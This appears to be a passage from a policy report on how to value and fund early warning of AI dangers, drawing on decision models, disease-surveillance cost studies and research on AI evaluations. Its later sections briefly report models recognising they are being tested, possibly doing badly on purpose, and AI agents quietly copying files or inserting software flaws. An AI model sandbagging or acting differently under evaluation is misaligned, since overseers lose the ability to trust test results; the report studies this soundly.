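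*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) offers a way to plan purchases together instead of one at a time. It divides a fixed budget between protecting parts of a network in advance and restoring them after uncertain signals of trouble. The calculation works backwards, first finding the best use of the remaining money for every possible set of signals and then setting the amount to spend in advance. A government could do much the same by working out what it would do with each possible warning before deciding how many tests to buy.

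### Self-insurance and self-protection

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to reduce a risk without buying insurance. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich give strong locks as an example of self-protection, fire sprinklers as an example of self-insurance, and good brakes as an example of both.

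Standing protection can make attacks less likely (self-protection), as a second proof of identity at login does for a hospital, or reduce the loss from an attack (self-insurance), as offline backups do. Backups that halved the loss saved 50 and left the imperfect warning worthless. Login controls that halved the probability of an attack would also save 50, but the warning would still be worth £3.75 million, because the remaining attacks would be large enough to justify a response. A funder who plans to buy both warning and standing protection therefore has a slight reason to prefer protection that makes attacks rarer.

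A warning by itself is neither self-protection nor self-insurance, because it doesn't change the probability or size of the loss until someone acts on it. The response can be self-protection, such as a developer withholding the dangerous model, or self-insurance, such as hospitals making backups before the attack.

Ehrlich and Becker's distinction also affects what a cautious buyer should choose. According to Courbage and colleagues, people who dislike risk more will spend more on reliable self-insurance, but not always more on self-protection. Someone who buys a better lock and is burgled anyway is worse off than if they had bought nothing. Likewise, if the tests miss an attack, the government loses £1,000 million plus the cost of the tests. With backups, it loses £500 million plus the cost of the backups. So a government that especially fears the worst case has a reason to prefer backups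 to a warning system that saves the same amount on average.

In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply the distinction to whole countries, using the example of an island that floods every other year. The island can build dikes, which make floods rarer, or stockpile food, which makes them less harmful. Without dikes, the islanders must set aside a pound of food in each dry year for every pound they want in a flood year. With dikes six feet high, the island floods once every six years, so they need to set aside only a fifth of a pound in each of the five dry years. The dikes therefore make it easier to stockpile food as well as making floods rarer.

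A government that puts different departments in charge of dikes and food may overlook this saving. Ihori and McGuire show that in their model the stockpile can then crowd out the dikes completely. They conclude that countries tend to focus too much on insurance and too little on reducing the odds of disaster. They don't base this on data from real budgets, but the same mistake could easily occur with AI. A ministry that pays for incident response would save money if developers released fewer dangerous models, but the testing institute's budget wouldn't reflect that saving.

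### Unknown probabilities

The formula needs a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one for new AI dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that forecasts of this kind will always be partly speculative. The next table shows how much the value of the original hospital warning depends on p if officials act on every warning.

| Chance of the attack | Best policy without a warning | Value of the warning (£ million) |
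|---|---|---|
| 4% | Do nothing | 0 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 22.5 |
| 25% | Either | 78.75 |
| 50% | Respond | 22.5 |
| 60% | Respond | 0 |

A warning is worth most when officials are least sure what to do without it, because a warning of a very unlikely attack is probably false, and officials should respond to a very likely one even when an imperfect test finds nothing. The tests are worth nothing if the chance of an attack is 4 per cent, but nearly £79 million if it is 25 per cent. Experts on AI often disagree by more than the gap between those two probabilities.

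Officials can still use the formula to find out which disagreements matter. If a programme costs £10 million, they only have to agree that p lies between about 7 and 55 per cent, since the tests are worth at least their cost anywhere in that range. They should be wary of demanding a precise figure first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can make it harder to gather the information that good governance needs.

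Some economists think people should treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. In one study that Courbage and colleagues describe, people who dislike not knowing the odds should spend more on both self-protection and self-insurance when the odds are unclear. This would support a larger total budget but offers little guidance on how to divide it. Courbage and colleagues also warn that theories of this kind do not clearly explain how people should update their beliefs as evidence arrives, which is a serious weakness in a method for valuing warnings.

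### Catastrophic losses

In the hospital example, a larger possible loss makes a warning more valuable only up to a point. As L rises from £1,000 million to £2,500 million, the value of the warning rises from £22.5 million to £94.5 million. Above £2,500 million, responding is worthwhile even without a warning, so the warning's value falls. It is £4.5 million when L is £10,000 million, and zero once L exceeds about £10,400 million. When the loss is that large, officials would do better to respond every year than to rely on tests that miss one attack in five.

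This supports standing protection against very large harms, provided that the response stays cheap. It may not, because stopping a model that millions of people depend on could cost far more than patching hospitals. If both C and L were ten times as large as in the original example, the warning would also be worth ten times as much, or £225 million. The value of warning of a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether the only effective response is too costly to carry out as a precaution.

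Average losses are also a poor guide for a government that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Stephenson simulates a month of forecasts for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and causes losses ten times the cost of protection. Forecasters should accept a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent to minimise average losses, but 23 per cent to minimise losses in a very bad month. The gap widens as the hazard gets rarer. A government most concerned about extreme losses should therefore accept more false alarms than the basic formula implies.

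If the possible loss includes human extinction, the calculation can justify almost any expense. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. Even at a low estimate of that risk, such as AI researcher Yann LeCun's, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. A more risk-averse planner would give up almost all consumption. No government spends close to this much, and most people would question the assumptions before accepting the result. The model suggests that a larger budget is justified, but dividing that budget still requires knowing how far each measure reduces the probability of extinction.

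### Harm that cannot be undone

The formula covers a single decision, but officials can sometimes wait and decide later. Courbage and colleagues use an example that could describe a company deciding whether to publish an open-weight model, which it can't recall once it is released. Publishing now brings an immediate benefit of 1. The long-run result will be either a gain of 3 or a loss of 3, with equal probability, so publishing now is worth 1 on average. A company that waits gives up the immediate benefit, but if it learns the long-run result before deciding, it will publish only in the good case, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average.

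Waiting would be worth nothing if no new information were coming. A testing programme and a delay are therefore complements too, and a pause without research would waste most of its value. In this example, a perfect test that took the whole delay would be worth 0.5, the difference in value between waiting and publishing now.

The same reasoning can favour keeping some of the budget in reserve, because a government can't get its money back after fortifying the wrong system. But the prospect of learning more doesn't always justify caution. In some of the climate models that Courbage and colleagues survey, the best policy is to emit more now if better information is on the way, because people will be able to adjust later. Assuming this about AI is risky if the harm would happen faster than people could adjust.

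### More than one decision-maker

The formula assumes that whoever decides on the response pays for it and suffers the whole loss if the attack succeeds. Officials may bear most of the cost of a response but only part of the loss. Suppose that a minister's department pays the full £150 million for emergency repairs but counts only a third of the damage as its own. To the minister, the repairs avert £200 million of damage rather than £600 million, so they are justified only if the chance of an attack is above 75 per cent. The hospital warning raises it to only 47 per cent, so the minister, who is the only person able to act on the warning, has no reason to do so. The warning is therefore worth nothing to the minister, although the formula values it at £22.5 million for the country. Better tests might eventually persuade the minister, but it would probably be cheaper for the Treasury to share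 the cost of the repairs.

The people who pay for protection may also not be the ones it protects, a point Mengesha made about AI companies. In Courbage and colleagues' model, where one person's problem can spread to others and people can't coordinate, everyone spends too little on self-protection. Countries may do the same. In Ihori and McGuire's model, one country can end up supplying both protection and insurance for a whole group. The countries that contribute nothing always gain, while the country that pays is no better off than it would have been alone. Britain's tests of AI models could have a similar result if other countries use the findings without helping to pay for them.

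Attackers also make decisions, but the models above hold p fixed however much a government spends on detection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a defender who divides a fixed budget between detection and prevention. In its model, detection also shifts some risk towards the most extreme losses. Once an attacker is capable enough, this harm outweighs the benefit of detection, and the best policy is to spend the whole budget on prevention. This conclusion depends on the assumption that detection makes extreme losses more likely, which may be reasonable for a trader's AI agents that change their behaviour under surveillance but is less plausible for a developer's private tests before release.

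### Which numbers the three positions dispute

People who want to put warning first are optimistic about s and f, and they expect one set of tests to cover many values of p and L. They also tend to think q is high where it matters most, because the developer who runs the test can act on the result. For loss of control, they believe standing protection could do little to reduce L.

People who want to put resilience first doubt q more than s, because they expect capabilities to spread before officials act. They also believe that each pound spent on standing protection reduces L for many dangers at once. If they are right, the return on protection is much larger than a calculation for any single danger would show.

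Advocates of a prepared response think that q, e and C depend mostly on planning, so if q is low, they would keep testing, buy a response team and agree on a trigger. The hospital example supports them when the team is affordable, because tests and a team together do better than any other pair. It supports the advocates of resilience if no realistic amount of money would raise q much above a half.

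## What outbreak surveillance studies show

Researchers have estimated the value of earlier warning more fully for disease outbreaks than for any other danger. For decades, public health agencies have paid to test sewage, sample hospital patients and collect reports from clinics so that they can detect outbreaks early. Several teams have now estimated what it is worth to learn of an outbreak a few days sooner, and their studies provide real numbers for terms whose values were invented in the hospital example.

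*Early Outbreak Detection and Control, and Prepandemic Preparedness*, a World Bank book chapter by Archer, Lee and colleagues, reports that economists have evaluated very few surveillance systems, mostly for a single disease. The Brown University Pandemic Center makes a similar complaint about sewage testing, and adds that funding surges in a crisis and then fades. Most of the estimates also come from simulations, because researchers can't observe the same epidemic both with and without a warning.

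### The price of a day in Ontario

People infected with the virus that causes Covid-19 soon start shedding it in their faeces, so laboratories can often detect it in sewage before many patients have seen a doctor. In 2023–24 the Canadian province of Ontario spent CA$15 million, or about CA$1 for each of its 14 million residents, on testing sewage at 59 sites three to five times a week.

Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada*, estimated whether testing wastewater for the COVID-19 virus is worth its cost. They built a model of the virus's spread and fitted it to Ontario's records from the wave caused by Omicron, a highly contagious variant that arrived in late 2021. Then they reran the model with public health measures starting one, three, five or ten days sooner. To be cautious, they assumed that the province would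 pay for testing for ten years and benefit in only one of them.

The health benefit was measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Health economists commonly treat a Canadian programme as good value if it costs less than CA$50,000 per QALY gained. The table gives the results for an outbreak in the tenth year, which is slightly less favourable to testing than one in the first year.

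| Days sooner | Net cost per QALY gained (CA$) | Most the province should pay per year (CA$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,186 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 12,926 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 1,737 | 55.1 |
| 10 | Saves money | 102.0 |

One day's warning isn't quite worth CA$15 million a year, but three days' warning is worth more than CA$30 million. Acting one day sooner would prevent about 81 deaths, and acting ten days sooner about 702. The value of each extra day falls slowly, from CA$11.6 million a year for the first day to about CA$9.4 million for each of the last five. Within this range, a funder can treat the value of a warning as roughly proportional to its lead time. When the researchers varied the costs, the health values and the year of the outbreak together, three days' warning was still good value in 77 per cent of simulations.

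The case is much weaker for a milder outbreak. XBB, a later variant, spread more slowly, and ten days' warning of a wave like it would prevent only about 79 deaths. With three days' warning, the programme would be good value only if such a wave occurred in at least six of every ten years.

All of these figures depend on the response to the warning. Sahakyan and colleagues assumed that public health measures would cut transmission by 75 per cent, based on fitting their model to the Omicron wave, and that each day of warning would bring the measures forward by a day. In the warning formula, they therefore assume that officials always act in time (q is 1) and respond very effectively (e is high). The researchers acknowledge that a government may not be able to sustain measures this effective over several outbreaks. This is a particular problem for the XBB result, which requires six successful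 responses in ten years.

They also left out the cost of the response, C, reasoning that the province would have taken similar measures later anyway. That is fair if starting earlier also means finishing earlier, but the omission could matter a great deal if it means extra weeks of restrictions.

### Stronger responses and what they cost

*The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response*, by Nascimento de Lima, Karr and colleagues, estimated what sewage tests and air sensors would be worth in the first year of a new pandemic like Covid-19. It compared them with syndromic surveillance, which looks for unusual numbers of people with particular symptoms. Five days' extra warning would lower deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people. The estimated net benefit was $1,450 a person, with a range from $609 to $2,740, and the paper concluded that such a system would be worth maintaining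 even if such a pandemic came only once a century. Spread over a hundred years, the benefit would be $14.50 a person each year, many times what Ontario spent.

This is a far larger benefit than the Ontario study found. One reason is probably that a new pandemic meets a population with little immunity. Another is the value each team put on a life. If the whole $1,450 came from preventing deaths, each death prevented would be valued at about $9.7 million, which is close to the values US agencies often use. The typical person who died in the Ontario model was 84, so at CA$50,000 per QALY, preventing that death would be valued at a few hundred thousand dollars at most. A comparison between a warning system and another way to save lives has to value lives the same way for both, or the result will mostly reflect the difference in valuation.

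Nascimento de Lima and colleagues also found that the benefit "hinges on the effectiveness of public health interventions". Mvundura, Ngwira and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of wastewater-based environmental surveillance for SARS-CoV-2*, measured how much it depends on them. They simulated a new variant of the Covid-19 virus arriving in Blantyre, Malawi, and Kathmandu, Nepal, where very few infected people got a clinical test. In the simulation, officials introduced mild measures, such as masks and distancing, once either sewage or clinical tests triggered an alert. Adding sewage tests made the response start a median of 20 days earlier in Blantyre and 10 days earlier in Kathmandu.

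Sewage testing in Blantyre saved 112 years of healthy life over six months if the response measures cut transmission by 10 per cent, and 1,203 years if they cut it by 30 per cent. Tripling the strength of the response therefore made the warning almost eleven times as valuable in Blantyre, and about nine times as valuable in Kathmandu. Changing the details of the sewage testing made much less difference.

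The benefit rises this steeply because strong enough measures make an outbreak shrink instead of only slowing its growth. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, measures that cut transmission by 20 per cent, the researchers' main assumption, reduce that number to 2. The outbreak keeps growing, and many of the people who avoid infection this month catch the virus next month. Measures that cut transmission by 75 per cent, as in the Ontario study, reduce the number to about 0.6, so the outbreak shrinks and many people escape infection altogether. A funder who expects a weaker response than Ontario's would probably overestimate the value of a day by scaling it down in proportion.

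Mvundura and colleagues also counted the cost of the response. When they included only the health service's costs, sewage testing in Blantyre cost $12 per year of healthy life saved, below their $61 threshold for good value in Malawi, and in Kathmandu it saved money. But they assumed that masks and distancing would make the whole population less productive, and that the measures would stay in place until the end of the six months, so an earlier start meant a longer response. With these losses included, the cost per year of healthy life saved rose to $1,005 in Blantyre and to $11,717 in Kathmandu, where the threshold was $249. The sewage tests themselves cost only about $129,000 in Blantyre and $195,000 in Kathmandu. The tests would be worthwhile to society as a whole only if measures that cut transmission by 10 per cent reduced productivity by less than 1 per cent.

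The difference from the Ontario study comes partly from different assumptions about what an early warning does. Sahakyan and colleagues assume that it starts the same response earlier, while Mvundura and colleagues assume that it adds days to the response. Governments probably do some of each. Officials who act early may be able to stop early, but only if their measures are strong enough to make the outbreak shrink.

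Two further findings match the hospital example. Mvundura and colleagues point out that if the response cost nothing, the best policy would be to keep it running all the time, just as very cheap repairs made the hospital tests worthless. Sahakyan and colleagues describe a Japanese study of a residential facility in which sewage testing was worth its cost at moderate levels of infection, but not at high or low ones. Similarly, the hospital tests were worth most when the chance of an attack was moderate.

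Evidence from real records is rarer. Somda, Perry and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the Cost-Effectiveness of the Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) System*, compared meningitis outbreaks in Burkina Faso before and after the country reformed its surveillance. After the reform, outbreaks typically peaked two weeks sooner and there were 43 fewer cases per 100,000 people. The reform cost about one US cent per person, according to Archer and colleagues. The return is impressive, but these records can't show how much of the improvement came from earlier warning, because meningitis epidemics vary from year to year and the reform was also meant to improve the response.

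### Searching for an unknown pathogen

Ontario's laboratories were testing for a known virus. Sahakyan and colleagues caution that sewage testing may be less useful early in an outbreak of a new virus, because developing a reliable test takes time. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this delay by reading the genetic material of everything in a sample, including organisms nobody was looking for.

*Threat Net* (Sharma, Pannu and colleagues, 2023) proposed using this method on patients with symptoms in hospital emergency departments. A network covering 30 per cent of the US population would cost between $400 million and $800 million a year. In the paper's simulation, the network had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a new virus like the one that causes Covid-19 by the time 79 people in the country had caught it and ten had gone to an emergency department. The Institute for Progress, a think tank,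 has proposed a federal sequencing system that would cost up to $100 million a year.

Threat Net would cost each American roughly $1.20 to $2.40 a year, and the cheaper system about 30 cents. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues estimate that either would be well worth its cost if it reliably gave five days' warning of a once-a-century pandemic. But a pandemic may well begin abroad. If foreign doctors had already identified the virus, Threat Net could still detect its arrival in the United States, which would be useful but less valuable than discovering the virus.

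Testing the wastewater of arriving aircraft could help detect outbreaks that start elsewhere. St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, simulated a network of 20 large airports. The network took 14 days on average to detect an outbreak that began in Geneva, but 67 days for one that began in Kalemie, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Much of the variation came from how often people in each place fly abroad. Detection is slower in places with few international travellers, and some of these places may also have few doctors able to recognise a new disease.

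Returns diminish quickly as such a network grows. The 20 airports detected outbreaks only about 20 per cent more slowly than a network of every international airport, and doubling their number cut detection time by less than 10 per cent. More sensitive testing doesn't help much either. If the tests catch twice as many infected passengers, the network can find the outbreak when half as many of them are on its flights. Because the number of infected passengers grows exponentially, this brings detection forward by only one doubling time, which is three days in an outbreak that doubles every three days. The same reasoning applies to anything that grows exponentially, so a funder with a reasonably good detector may do better to buy a faster response than a second detector.

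Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, found a much larger gain. They compared testing wastewater from arriving aircraft with testing intensive care patients in England and Wales. For a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, sampling between a quarter and half of the aircraft would detect it 22 to 26 days earlier than testing patients, when there would be at least 20 times fewer cases. Follow-up tests substantially reduced the risk of false detections.

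### Whether someone would have noticed anyway

Sceptics of early detection doubt that governments would gain much from it in practice. They argue that a fast, severe outbreak soon fills hospitals, where doctors notice it without any special system, so the gain is only the time between the system's alarm and the doctors'. Officials may then use up that time confirming the threat. A genetic sequence from sewage is not linked to a patient, so someone must still find out who is ill and how badly. Suppose a laboratory finds a new virus on day 12 and officials need ten days to establish that it is dangerous. If a cluster of very sick patients would have convinced them by day 20, the laboratory's finding has gained them no time. Even a confirmed warning is of little use to a government that has no effective response.

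The sceptics make an exception for slow outbreaks without symptoms. A virus that spreads for years before anyone falls ill could infect much of the world before doctors noticed, and only deliberate testing would reveal it sooner.

The best test of these claims comes from Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*. They simulated the start of the pandemic in Wuhan with various monitoring systems already in place. Routine testing of hospital patients would have found the virus after about 2,300 cases instead of 3,400, roughly three days earlier. Sewage testing would have been slower than doctors were, because each treatment plant in the model served 650,000 people, which would have made a few infections hard to detect. It would have been faster in areas with fewer than 480,000 people. They concluded that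 none of the systems would have changed the course of the pandemic.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the average number of cases at the moment of detection:

**cases ≈ d × R^g / p**

Here d is the number of cases the system must detect before it raises the alarm, p is the chance of detecting each case, and R is the number of people each case infects. The delay between infection and detection is g, measured in generations of the disease (the time one infected person takes to infect the next). With made-up values of d = 3, p = 5 per cent, R = 2.5 and g = 3, the system raises the alarm after about 940 cases. Doubling the coverage, p, halves that to about 470. Shortening the delay by one generation instead reduces it to 375. When a disease spreads this fast, getting results a little sooner can help more than testing twice as many people.

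Testing wastewater from flights would have been very unlikely to detect the Wuhan outbreak before hospitals did. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics* (Jin, Dickens and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if 20 major airports had tested every incoming flight, they would have had a 0.9 per cent chance of finding the virus by 30 December 2019, when hospitals in Wuhan had already reported unexplained pneumonia. The chance rose to 93 per cent by 22 January, the day before the city's lockdown.

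This result can be reconciled with the three-week gain in Reddy and colleagues' study because the two studies made different comparisons. Reddy and colleagues compared airport tests with intensive care units in a country that the virus was entering, whereas Jin and colleagues in effect compared them with doctors in the city where it began. Airport testing looks useful for a country that wants to know when a disease has arrived, or that doesn't expect to hear promptly from the place where it started. It is less likely to detect an outbreak before competent local doctors who report what they see.

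The sceptics are also right that some diseases leave little room for faster detection. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to find a new pathogen among deployed soldiers: watching for symptoms, using wearable sensors, and sampling the environment. Environmental sampling was fastest, followed by the sensors, but both lost much of their advantage over watching for symptoms when the disease spread quickly or few cases were symptomless.

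However, each day gained also matters more in a fast outbreak. Jin and colleagues estimated that infections in Wuhan grew at a rate of 0.28 a day, doubling about every two and a half days. At that rate, starting a response three days sooner means there are fewer than half as many cases when it begins. If infections doubled every 15 days, there would be only 13 per cent fewer. A warning system may therefore prevent more harm in a fast outbreak even if it gains fewer days.

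Three days is also the lead time at which Ontario's programme became good value. So a warning can be worth the money without changing the course of a pandemic, provided the system is cheap and the response is strong. But three days is a small gain to rely on. Liu and colleagues' model was off by about a week on average when predicting the date of each US state's first detected Covid-19 case.

Measured lead times also vary. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)*, a study of a city of one million people, found that sewage gave five days' warning of Covid-19 outbreaks and nine or ten of influenza, but none of RSV, a common respiratory virus. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater*, a study in southeastern Germany, could not establish a consistent lead for influenza or RSV, and it cites earlier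 work in which sewage results lagged ordinary influenza surveillance by about a week. According to *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, part of the apparent lead comes from delays in clinical reporting. If so, a health ministry might gain some of that warning time more cheaply by getting clinics to report faster.

### Confirmation and credibility

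Most of the models cover confirmation only briefly, so they can't settle the sceptics' second point. Mvundura and colleagues allowed only four days between taking a sewage sample and starting the response, which seems optimistic for a pathogen nobody has seen before. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a scenario in which sewage from three American cities contains a virus 15 per cent different from known influenza strains. Laboratories have the data within 24 hours. Officials must then work out whether it is contamination or the start of a pandemic, who has the authority to act, and what to tell the public. The centre says that every sequencing system of this kind now in development or use faces this problem.

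Data from Ebola outbreaks suggest that outbreaks grow larger when confirmation is slow. Archer and colleagues report that countries detected 12 Ebola outbreaks between 2013 and 2022. Nine were confirmed within 33 days, and each of those stayed below 150 cases. The West African epidemic took 110 days to confirm and caused 28,610 reported cases. A later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo took 93 days to confirm and reached 3,470 cases. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of delay, because places that are slow to confirm an outbreak often also have weak hospitals or armed conflict, which would make outbreaks harder to control even with a prompt warning.

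Setting a deadline for confirming an outbreak can keep confirmation from using up the lead time. Many countries now measure themselves against a target called 7-1-7: seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the early response. Eight of the 15 days come after detection. Archer and colleagues say that countries use the target to find out which stage is delaying them, and a budget-maker could use it in the same way to decide which stage to fund.

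Officials also have to believe the result. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* lists credibility with the people who can start a response among the properties of a sampling method, along with cost and the ability to detect an outbreak. Sewage is at a disadvantage because it can't distinguish mild disease from severe, as Liu and colleagues note, whereas a hospital patient is evidence of both the pathogen and the harm it does. A system that detects an outbreak slightly later but convinces officials at once could therefore produce an earlier response. Money spent on a detector is easily wasted if nobody considers whether officials will believe its results. *Improving utility and value of wastewater-based epidemiology data for community stakeholders* (2026) reports that agencies have abandoned or underused many well-designed programmes because the people producing the data had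 too little connection with its intended users.

### Slow and silent outbreaks

The evidence supports the sceptics' exception. Liu and colleagues found that hospital monitoring could have detected HIV/AIDS 110 weeks sooner, using the same model that estimated a gain of three days for Covid-19. People can carry HIV for years without serious illness, so doctors saw few signs of it while it spread.

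Polio is similar, because most people who catch it have no symptoms. Liu and colleagues estimate that sewage testing can find a polio outbreak when it is about half the size it would otherwise have reached. Israel's public health laboratories have tested sewage every month since 1989. *Wastewater Surveillance for Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes how this testing helped detect a wild poliovirus outbreak in the town of Rahat in 2013–14. A vaccine already existed, so health officials could respond effectively to the warning.

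Years of extra warning aren't necessarily worth a hundred times as much as a few days, because each day matters less in a slow outbreak and the benefit still depends on having a test, a treatment or a way to change people's behaviour. But a longer warning gives a government time to develop these, whereas a few days' warning helps only if they are ready.

### From outbreaks to AI failures

A funder of AI safety could copy the Ontario researchers' method of estimating the value of a day of lead time separately from the system that supplies it. The funder could estimate what a hospital network would save if it had one more week to patch a flaw, then how many weeks each source of warning is likely to provide. The second estimate depends on how soon people would notice the problem without that source. Staff will know within hours if ransomware shuts down several hospitals, but nobody may notice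 for months if an AI agent is slowly copying confidential files or inserting flaws into software. Monitoring AI systems in use will probably gain the most time on failures that are hard to notice, much as surveillance does for HIV and polio. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took days to trace to its own agents, falls between these extremes.

For AI failures too, it seems that the value of early warning depends on the response, and that small improvements can add up to a large one. If an attack spreads between computers faster than engineers can repair them, it keeps growing, and early warning mainly delays the damage. Once repairs outpace the spread, the attack shrinks, and each hour of warning prevents some machines from ever being infected. A funder who paid for half the engineers needed might see little benefit and wrongly conclude that the warning was useless. The cost of the response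 also matters, as it did in Malawi and Nepal, because suspending a widely used model is rather like asking a whole city to stay at home.

Outbreak surveillance has no close equivalent to testing an AI system before release, because it begins after somebody has caught the disease. These studies are therefore most useful to a funder for valuing incident reports and the monitoring of AI systems in use. Estimates based on outbreaks may undervalue dangerous-capability evaluations, which can prevent even the first incident if the developer is willing to act on the results.

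The numbers from outbreak studies don't carry over to AI. Epidemiologists can value a day of warning because they know roughly how fast a disease grows. Its biology and people's habits limit how many others each patient infects, and epidemiologists can soon estimate the doubling time from early cases. AI capabilities have no such rate. A company can give a new model to millions of users in an afternoon, while Toner's adaptation buffer may last many months. Without some idea of which timescale applies, nobody can say whether a week of warning is worth a great deal or nothing.

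Epidemiologists also have repeated events to learn from. Sahakyan and colleagues fit their model to two waves of the same disease in the same province, and Archer and colleagues compared a dozen Ebola outbreaks. There have been far fewer serious AI incidents, and they often involved models that companies have since replaced. The assumption that an Omicron-like wave comes once in ten years is little more than an informed guess, but it would be hard to estimate the frequency of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals even that well.

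Human attackers can find out where detectors are and avoid them, which a virus can't do even though it evolves. Some AI models can already distinguish a test from real use. A detector's past performance is therefore a poor guide to its future performance once an attacker knows how it works. Outbreak surveillance could face the same problem if someone used AI to help design a pathogen, because they could choose one that causes few early symptoms. An attacker might prefer the slow, silent outbreaks that are exceptions in nature.

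## How reliably AI failures can be detected in advance

The hospital example assumed that tests detect 80 per cent of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases. Real AI tests don't come with figures like these. A laboratory can measure a sewage test's sensitivity by trying it on samples that contain a known amount of virus. To do the same, AI evaluators would need one set of models known to be dangerous and another known to be safe, and nobody has either for the most serious dangers. Any estimate of the two rates has to come from indirect evidence.

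### Why passing a test proves little

A capability test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may not have given it the right instructions, tools or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type on a computer security benchmark. With better tools built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

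Barnett and Thiergart thought that testing for misuse could work in principle, because evaluators only have to find what an attacker could get out of a model. Evaluators may manage this against amateurs, since they can test versions without safety training and retrain a model to bring out dangerous skills. They are less likely to outdo a foreign intelligence service, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

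Predicting the abilities of future models is harder. Developers look for precursors, easier skills that should appear before a dangerous one. But the dangerous skill might follow sooner than they expect, or a breakthrough in training might produce both at once. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", which is a much weaker guarantee than early warning.

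Two sceptics held that view in late 2024, and several of their worries have since become practical problems. They discussed models that might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. In 96 per cent of runs of one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. This makes a good result harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the model behaved differently. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list evaluations that still work on such models as a research priority.

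Barnett and Thiergart also warned that tests on a finished model could come too late. By October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was reporting in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Some emerged during the tests. An evaluation that gives an agent realistic tools and internet access is more likely to reveal what it can do, but also more likely to let it do harm.

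### A mathematical model of missed dangers

Bova and colleagues built a model of how capability testing falls behind. They place every danger on a single scale and assume that each test looks for a particular level. Evaluators estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above the system's true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

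Suppose officials care about one threshold on this scale. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have noticed a model crossing it is

**1 − e^(−k × g)**

where g is how far the model has gone past the threshold, k is the sensitivity of the tests per level, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If sensitivity varies, k × g becomes the total sensitivity over the levels between the threshold and the model.

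Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and one set of tests four times as sensitive as another. Setting k to 2 and 0.5 reproduces their results. The table also includes a case in which evaluators run out of money for harder tests, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6.

| Tests | Average lag in levels, if they detect the crossing | Chance of missing it altogether |
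|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 | Close to zero |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 | Just under 10 per cent |
| Strong to level 6, then very weak | Just under 0.5 | About 10 per cent |
| Weak to level 6, then very weak | 1.3 | About 40 per cent |

If officials set the threshold above the point where tests become scarce, the chance of missing it rises past 80 per cent, even for evaluators with strong tests at easier levels.

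On this account, the detection rate of a set of tests depends on how far a model is past the threshold. Strong tests would reach the 80 per cent in the hospital example only once a model was 0.8 levels past the threshold, and weak ones only once it was 3.2 levels past. The length of the delay depends on how fast AI improves. If danger rises by one level every six months, an average lag of 1.5 levels is nine months, which would use up most of a 12-month adaptation buffer.

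Testing also appears to have diminishing returns in this model. If sensitivity, k, is proportional to spending and the scale has no upper limit, the average lag is 1/k levels. Doubling k from 0.5 to 1 shortens the lag by one level, doubling it again by half a level, and doubling it once more by a quarter.

Early detection also depends on how testing money is spent. Evaluators who test only for dangers just beyond today's models fall further behind if progress speeds up. Those who test only for a distant threshold don't see models approaching it, so they can't say how long there is to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two kinds of test. They also find that delay makes the work harder, because evaluators who start late have to build the same tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

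In one of their simulations, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as competition increases. The estimates stay accurate for a while because the early tests still cover the newest models, but errors grow quickly once models advance beyond what the tests cover. Years of accurate results would therefore give a government little assurance about future estimates if its evaluators had stopped building harder tests.

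All these numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations and found it too difficult to work out how sensitive the tests were. They also assume no false alarms in their model, so evidence about those has to come from other sources.

### What a good answer costs

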